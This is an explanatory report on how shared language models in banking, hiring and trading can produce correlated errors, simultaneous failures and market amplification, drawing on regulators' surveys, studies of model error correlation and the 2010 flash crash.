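# Systemic risk from wiring language models into finance, software and other operations

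## What it means for a system, and not only a model, to fail

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as placing an order or changing a piece of code, as well as answer questions. Banks, hospitals, shops and software companies now build language models into their daily work, and many of them rent the model from one of a few providers, the companies that train models or run them for others. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a credit market or a payment network, stops doing its job and seriously harms those who depend on it. Testing one model before release is not enough to assess this risk, because it shows only how that model behaves on the cases the testers thought to try.

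Suppose that twenty banks buy the same model, which reads a small company's accounts and recommends whether to lend. Each bank tests the model on its own past loans, finds that it does better than the bank's loan officers, and approves it. A year later the government lets companies postpone a tax bill. The model counts the postponed tax as profit, so all twenty banks start lending too much to the same weak companies in the same month. None of the banks' tests could have caught this error, because no past loan file contained such a postponement.

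Sharing a model makes banks more likely to run into trouble at the same time. Suppose any given bank's model has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. If the twenty banks use unrelated models, an average of 0.2 banks a year run into trouble, and the chance that three or more do so in the same year is about one in a thousand. If they share one model, the average is still 0.2 banks a year, but the fault hits all twenty in about one year in a hundred and none in the other years. The banks' individual risk files would not show this difference, because each bank's chance of trouble is 1% a year in both cases.

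If one bank out of twenty misjudges its borrowers, the other nineteen can compensate, but not if they all make the same mistake. Similarly, a sound company that one bank wrongly refuses can try another, which doesn't help if the second bank's model refuses it for the same reason. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, wrote that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit, and could also cut some households or businesses off from services.

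A specialist's shared model, though, may well be better than twenty that banks build themselves. If sharing cut the chance of a serious fault from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of banks affected would fall to 0.04 a year, and each bank would be right to switch. The system is worse off only if twenty simultaneous failures do much more damage than twenty separate ones. That seems likely in lending, because the damage depends on whether borrowers and depositors have somewhere else to go.

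Supervisors divide their work in the same way. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability to a parliamentary committee, describes the supervision of single firms separately from that of the system. Supervision of single firms, called microprudential supervision, includes principles that the Bank issued in 2023 on how a bank should manage the risks of its models. An examiner visiting the seventh of the twenty banks would ask for the test results, the name of the manager responsible, and the fallback, meaning the second provider, older system or manual process that the bank would use if the model failed. The bank could have good answers to all of these questions.

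Macroprudential supervisors, who oversee the financial system as a whole, start with information that no single bank has, namely how many other banks bought the same model and whether their fallbacks all rely on the same second provider. They also have to consider responses that are prudent for one bank but harmful when all banks make them at once, such as calling in loans.

### Two uses of "systemic risk"

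Financial authorities commonly use a definition of systemic risk drawn up for the G20 governments in 2009 by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators across countries). Under this definition, systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system and could have serious negative consequences for the real economy.

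Under this test, a bank that loses a billion pounds on bad loans hasn't caused a systemic event if its customers can still pay, borrow and withdraw. A sharp fall in share prices may not be one either. The three bodies also proposed judging how much an institution or market matters to the system by its size, how closely it is connected to others, and how easily others could replace it. A fairly small supplier can therefore be systemically important if nobody else can do what it does.

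The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. The risk must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that use the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

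A risk can be systemic under one definition and not the other. The lending model in the example might be small, specialised and cheap to train, which would put it outside the Act's category, but it would still threaten a credit market. A very capable model that could help someone build a weapon may fall under the Act even if no bank has ever used it. The Act's definition starts from what a model can do, whereas the financial authorities start from what a system must keep doing. From here on, this report uses "systemic risk" in the financial authorities' sense.

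### From chip to customer

Several firms stand between the maker of a chip and a person applying for a loan. A chip company supplies processors to a cloud company, which installs them in data centres and rents out computing power. A provider uses that power to train a language model and run it for paying users. A software vendor builds the model into a product, such as a program that drafts credit assessments. The deploying firm, here a bank, connects the product to its own records and staff. The applicant usually sees only the bank.

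The bank doesn't see the whole chain either. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside. For outside systems, firms otherwise relied mostly on vendors' assurances and contracts. Providers also change their models after the sale. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group of regulators and practitioners said that firms have little control over these updates, which often arrive at short notice.

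Because the chain branches, brand names are a poor guide to how varied a market is. Twenty banks might use lending software from twenty vendors who all build on one provider's model, or they might use twenty different models that all run in one cloud company's data centres. In the survey, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. To know whether its fallback is independent of its main system, a bank has to trace the suppliers of both, down to the chips.

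### How trouble spreads

A common shock is one event that hits many firms at once because they share something. For example, a data centre loses power and forty insurers stop processing claims within the same hour, even if they have no dealings with each other. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one firm or program to others connected with it, as when a bank's payment agent freezes and companies waiting for its transfers can't pay their own suppliers. Amplification is feedback in which reactions to a disturbance make it larger, as when trading agents sell because a price has dropped, their sales push the price lower, and more agents sell.

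The twenty banks could go through a common shock, amplification and contagion in one bad year. The misread tax bills are the common shock. Amplification follows if the banks discover the error and all stop lending to the affected industries, because companies that would have survived then run out of cash and default, which gives the banks a further reason to stop lending. If one of the banks fails and can't repay what it borrowed from the others, its failure spreads to them by contagion.

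Amplification can also happen without a fault. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee, in its November 2026 assessment, considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent worked as its owner intended, so testing a single agent would reveal no defect.

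According to the Bank of England minutes, members of the consortium thought that speed, greater autonomy and shared dependencies could produce correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. In another workshop, the group is studying how automation, speed and shared technical dependencies might change how stress spreads through financial markets. These are informed judgements about what could happen rather than reports of an actual crisis.

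### Which market could crash

People who argue about whether "AI could crash the market" often mean different things. Some mean that language models could disrupt a market or service in which they trade, lend, pay or advise. Others mean that the market that finances AI companies could fall because investors decide the companies will earn less than they had hoped, which could happen even if every deployed model worked perfectly.

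Breeden's letter treats the two under separate headings and gives an example of how easily they can be confused. Early in 2026, software companies' shares fell, partly because investors feared that AI would disrupt their business, but nothing in the letter suggests that AI agents did the selling.

In November 2026 central banks were watching both kinds of risk. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions heavy reliance on a few outside providers and share valuations that depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes repeated swings in those expectations since July. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters that the Bank thought AI financing, with its growing and opaque debts, made stress in one area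 increasingly likely to spread to another.

The two readings overlap when a fall in share prices leaves a provider without funding. The provider may then have to cut or close a service that banks and hospitals use, which would disrupt their operations.

### How far deployment has gone

The best count of agents in finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. The shares below refer to those 105, and the last column gives the rough number of firms.

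| What the firm's agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that humans make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a human must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy: start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

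The shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms evidently run agents at several levels. The most common agents did office work or wrote code. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within the coming year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Large trading firms seem to be just as careful. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November, named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among those that don't let AI decide trades by itself.

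These figures are self-reported and describe the participants, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. A count of firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank, although size matters a great deal for systemic risk. By Lewis Silkin's account, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. The word "agent" is also loosely defined, so some of the gap between Britain's 80% and Hong Kong's 30% may come from what each regulator counted as one. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026, and found that 30% had adopted agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it.

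In April 2026 the Bank's Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter.

That judgement is more reassuring about some mechanisms than others. Agents that can't trade or pay can't set off a spiral of automatic selling, so for now the low figures for autonomy are real evidence against that kind of crash. They are much weaker evidence against a common shock, which can happen without autonomy. In the example of the twenty banks, the model only made recommendations, but twenty loan officers who each accept the same mistaken recommendation will make the same bad loans.

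## Why errors from shared models do not cancel out

In the example of the twenty banks, every loan officer used the same model, so every bank made the same mistake. Banks that use different models should be safer, because one bank's error may offset another's. This benefit shrinks as errors become more correlated, meaning that different models, or copies of one model, tend to go wrong on the same cases.

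### The risk floor

Suppose N lenders each estimate how likely a company is to default. Each lender's error is zero on average, and its variance (the average of the squared error) is s². Let r be the average correlation between two lenders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. How much the company can borrow depends roughly on the average of the lenders' estimates, so the market's error depends on the error in that average.

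The variance of the sum of the errors consists of the N individual variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of lenders. Each covariance is r·s² on average. Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average:

Variance of the average error = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks as more lenders join. The second term, the risk floor, doesn't contain N, so that part of the average error remains however many lenders there are.

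If N = 100 lenders each make errors with variance s² = 1, the variance of their average error is 0.01 when the errors are independent. With a correlation of r = 0.3, it is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, about thirty times as much. Another 900 lenders would only bring it down to 0.3007. Averaging across 100 lenders with this correlation therefore reduces error little more than averaging across three independent ones.

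The formula leaves out one kind of shared error. If every model overrates every company by the same amount, the correlation is unaffected, because correlation measures how errors vary around their mean. Averaging the models' estimates doesn't reduce this bias.

### Many failures at once

An average can also hide how failures cluster. If each of the twenty banks in the earlier example has a 5% chance of a serious mispricing, the expected number of failures is one, whether the banks are independent or all share one fault. But ten or more independent banks fail together only about once in 90 million trials, while all twenty fail in 5% of trials if they share the fault.

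Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and there the correlation between pairs of banks turns out to be a poor guide. The two middle rows of this table have the same correlation:

| How faults arise | Correlation between any two banks | Ten or more fail | All twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1 in 90 million | Practically never |
| Bad spells: in about 22% of trials, each bank separately has a 23% chance of a fault; otherwise none does | 0.19 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 20 trillion |
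| A shared fault in 1% of trials; otherwise each bank separately has a 4% chance | 0.19 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One shared fault | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

Each bank's chance of a fault is about 5% in every row. A supervisor who knew that figure and the correlation between every pair of banks couldn't tell the second row from the third.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of the third row's pattern in real models. He gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one that used each pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The models seem to share some cause of failure that the pairwise correlations don't capture.

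Seventeen problems is a small number, though, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A problem with a wrong answer key would also look like one that all 67 models failed. Chen also counted every problem that all the models got wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. This matters because lenders who misjudge a company in different directions do less damage than lenders who all overrate it.

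### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right. The paper uses the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

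When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly offer ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random picking is a weak baseline because many multiple-choice questions contain a tempting wrong answer, which two students who had never met might both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that some questions are harder. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each question, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers match, then checks whether the tested pair's wrong answers match more often than that. This controls for tempting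 answers, but it also excludes any mistake that all models share, so it can only show whether two models are more alike than most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

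Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so their expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

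CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which some earlier measures did not. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. If one model gives two answers 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, CAPA treats the models as similar even though their top answers differ.

Newer studies have gone beyond multiple-choice tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody is likely to have memorised. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. This figure was partly due to a few questions with enormous answers, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared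 error by only about 5%. In three of the paper's four comparisons, pooling the models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.04, whereas pooling would have reduced it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models acting as judges that pick the better of two answers. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Across the six leading judges, the average was 0.44, which by the risk floor formula makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

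The figure that sounds most alarming, an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, is probably the weakest evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports it for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The paper compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work on different questions.

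However, Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, which alone produces a high correlation. If half the events happened, two people who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore very weak evidence that the models' forecasts are alike. His finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence of a shared error, which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

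Together, these studies make it hard to believe that models from different providers err independently. None of them measured errors on real loan decisions, so they don't give a value of r for lending. The correlation also varies considerably with the task and the measure used.

### Why separately built models err alike

The most obvious possible cause of shared errors is shared training data. Providers train their models on overlapping parts of the public internet, so a mistake that is common there can end up in all of them. The best experimental evidence comes from systems simpler than modern language models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with sets of models trained on three datasets that researchers use to study fairness. When the models shared training data, they reliably failed the same individuals more often. Because the researchers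 controlled what was shared, this is evidence that sharing data causes models to fail the same people.

Similar training may also lead models to make the same errors. After initial training, most providers tune their models to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of the answers. If raters at different companies reward the same habits, the models may become more alike. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. They call their analysis of causes preliminary.

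Models can also share components. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences, two models gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same underlying architecture, and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often. The most accurate models, which careful buyers would choose, may therefore also be the most likely to fail together.

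Finally, developers sometimes train a new model on the output of an existing one, which can pass on the existing model's mistakes. Buyers may have no way of finding out. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A shared origin would explain the match, but nobody has confirmed one.

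Models sometimes make the same error because they share a particular misunderstanding. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examined how well language models guess the numbers in a statistical model before seeing the data. Across 34 such numbers, the errors of one Claude and two Gemini models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, partly because the models confused the effect of a factor considered alone with its effect when other factors stay the same. For instance, houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, mainly because they are bigger, but an extra bedroom in a house of fixed size may add nothing to the price. Removing this confusion from the errors lowered the correlations on real datasets, but they persisted in a test with randomised data, so the models must share other mistakes too.

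A lender could easily run into the same confusion. If its model attributed the effect of a borrower's income to the borrower's job, the lender would misjudge every applicant whose income was unusual for their job. A second model from another provider might well make the same error and so appear to confirm the first model's results.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

A monoculture is a population of decision-makers that rely on the same model or on very similar ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

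In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other evaluator's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own evaluator than with the same algorithm. A firm that hires second and uses the algorithm gets the second candidate on the shared list. Its own evaluator might rank someone else first, and that person is on average a better choice.

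At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. But the firm would do better with the human evaluator if its rival also relied on a human, because a less accurate rival takes the best candidate less often. Both firms would therefore hire better people if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will strictly prefer it whatever the other does, although both will still end up worse off than with human evaluators.

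This result depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second. A firm must also have better candidates left to choose from when its rival is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing makes no difference. They also give an example with fifteen candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the humans, everyone gains from sharing it.

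The losses in their worked examples are modest. With two firms and three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible in theory, because a bad hire can cost a firm more than it earns. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

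On this evidence, everyday monoculture seems more likely to do small, persistent harm than to cause crashes. That harm could still be hard to notice, because each firm would correctly report that the algorithm does better than its own staff.

### When every employer rejects the same person

The total quality of hires doesn't measure what happens to the people who aren't hired. Bommasani and colleagues studied outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated.

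If five employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 3% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all five. If the employers use the same system with the same criteria, they all reject the same 50%, which is 16 times as many. Applying elsewhere then doesn't help a rejected applicant, and the same is true for a company seeking a loan from lenders that share a model.

This can happen without employers coordinating if they buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues cite HireVue, a hiring software vendor that reported having 700 client companies in 2021, including more than 30% of the hundred largest American firms. Vendors may adapt their software to each client, so a shared vendor doesn't guarantee identical decisions.

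Human employers can also reject the same people, for good reasons or because of a common prejudice. But some are more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so many applicants could find a fairer employer elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real résumés against real job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter.

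Using several models was therefore much better than using one, but the models' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes.

A second simulation modelled a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms. Each firm filled one job, so 30 people were hired however the firms chose them. When all the firms used one model, the people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the same favourites received many offers and could choose among them. But sending more applications helped less. An applicant who sent 30 was only about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

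### Can accuracy or variety make up for it?

The most common reply is that a shared model may err less often, and the risk floor formula shows how much better it would have to be. If all hundred lenders share one model, r is 1 and the variance of the average error is the variance of that model's error. To do as well as a hundred lenders using their own models with s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the shared model would need a variance of 0.307, 69% lower than each lender's own. Yet each lender's estimates improve as long as the shared model's variance is below 1, so lenders gain from switching even when that variance is above 0.307 and the switch makes the market's average estimate worse.

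Some evidence supports the reply for ordinary errors. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models had more correlated errors than models picked at random. Among the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. In one test, the best of 15 models got 92.3% of questions right. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model had one would have raised the score to 96.7%, but each of the four automatic methods he tried for choosing a model captured at most a small part of that gain.

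Making a shared model more accurate does less to prevent simultaneous failures than making the banks' errors independent. If a better shared model cut the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 0.1%, all twenty banks would still fail together about once in a thousand trials. Banks whose models failed independently would almost never all fail at once, even if each model had a 5% chance of a fault.

Switching providers seems to restore less variety than one might expect. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between those from different providers. On harder questions, the gap was only 0.02. Choosing a different type of model may work better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of just 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model. However, the open-weight models were less accurate on that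 test, so a bank that wanted this variety would have to accept a less accurate second model.

There is less evidence about prompts and other ways of setting up a model. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't help much. In the study of Fermi questions, repeated answers from one model varied independently around its average, so pooling them removes the random variation but not the model's systematic error.

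Changing the form of the task can make errors somewhat less likely to match. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models translate programming tasks into formal statements of what the program must do. Two wrong statements in the same formal language had the same meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two statements were in different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

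Banks can also adapt a shared model with their own data. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a large general-purpose model did not always make failures coincide more, and that the effect depended on how the model was adapted. Retraining the whole model for each task led to more varied outcomes than leaving it unchanged and training only a simple final layer. A bank that only adds its own instructions to a rented model uses neither method.

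*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and then review one another's work. The paper warns that the 21 methods could amount to "a single hidden bet" if all the agents run on one language model. The risk lies mainly in the agents' judgements, because the methods differ and ordinary software does the calculations. The paper proposes using several language models and keeping some methods free of them, but it doesn't test whether this reduces the correlation between the agents' judgements.

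Human checks could restore variety if the people checking form their own views. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it took the crowd's "after" forecast from early 2023, when few people had used a language model for long. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A loan officer who has to review many files quickly may have more reason to defer.

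## How trading agents could amplify a market fall

Lenders who share an error make the same bad loans even if none of them knows what the others are doing. If many trading agents share an error, it can keep growing, because traders react to prices and their own trades move those prices.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers a share index by 1%, and each 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to lower the index by a further 0.6%. That 0.6% fall triggers sales that take off another 0.36%, which trigger sales that take off 0.216%, and so on. Treating these small percentages as if they simply add up, the total fall is:

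1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%

If k is the further fall that each 1% fall triggers, the total is 1/(1 − k), and it rises steeply as k approaches 1:

| Further fall triggered by each 1% fall (k) | Total fall after bad news worth 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.25% |
| 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.9% | 10% |
| 1% or more | No limit until something stops it |

When k is 1% or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before. The fall then continues until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

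k depends on how much the agents sell when the price falls and how far each sale moves the price. If agents sell $300 million of shares for every 1% fall, and every $100 million of sales lowers the index by 0.2%, then k is 0.6%. If some of the usual buyers leave, so that $100 million of sales lowers the index by 0.4%, k doubles to 1.2% even though the agents behave as before, and each fall causes a larger one. Bargain hunters lower k. In the original market, if they bought $100 million for every 1% fall, net sales would drop to $200 million, k would be 0.4% and the total fall would be about 1.7%.

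It therefore matters how similar the agents are. Agents with different strategies are more likely to include some that buy when others sell, and they sell at different moments. If a hundred funds sell at different points between a 1% and a 20% fall, their sales arrive gradually. If they all take their limit from the same model and sell after a 5% fall, k stays close to zero until the index has fallen 5%, and then it jumps. Measuring k on ordinary days would not reveal this risk.

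### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading produced a spiral of this kind on May 6, 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of the debt crisis in Greece. Much of the trading in American shares follows the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting for the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so each sale was likely to move the price further than usual.

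At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of this size had taken the company more than five hours.

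High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they started selling to reduce their holdings, and with few other buyers around, they increasingly sold to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program responded to trading volume, so this reselling led it to sell faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

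By 2:45 p.m., the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared, and the price steadied and soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51 p.m., but its sales did far less damage once there were buyers again, and prices rose.

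The pause ended the fall in the futures, but many individual shares were still falling. Automated trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, and many of those systems now stopped. Some firms reduced their trading and others left the market. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which market makers (firms that offer to both buy and sell) post only because the rules require them to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their prices moments before. Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

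Stopping was sensible for each firm, since its system couldn't check whether the prices were real. But when many firms stopped together, they removed the buyers that all of them were counting on. Language-model agents could have the same problem even if they were much more intelligent than the fund's program. An agent that understood the situation might refuse to sell shares in a sound company for a cent, but it might also decide that the market had become too strange to trade in. If thousands of agents decided this at once, there would again be nobody to sell to.

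The recovery after the five-second pause suggests that buyers existed but needed a moment to respond, although one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. People still disagree about who was to blame. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 report doesn't mention, with placing large E-Mini orders that day without intending to carry them out.

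### Do language models trade alike?

Language models would have to react alike to cause a similar spiral. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study so far of whether they do, and its results are mixed.

They start by splitting each trader's order into two parts:

Order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps push the price towards its true value. Ross and colleagues call the part of an order that responds to this gap corrective, and λ (lambda) is its strength. The remainder is everything else that affects the order, such as a recent trend, the tone of the news or how much cash the trader has left. If different traders' remainders are correlated, they leave a risk floor, as lenders' errors do.

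To measure this correlation, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in gap, price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Capability and a shared provider together explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs with the Arena ratings and 58.0% with the MMLU-Pro scores. In both cases, only capability was a significant predictor.

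The correlation was also large. The remainder of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring this below 0.010. Averaging two independent models would reduce the variance by about as much.

However, the evidence that capability causes the similarity is weaker than it appears. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs. The significance tests treat the pairs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with other models even if their underlying tendencies were the same. Averaging five answers removes only part of this random variation.

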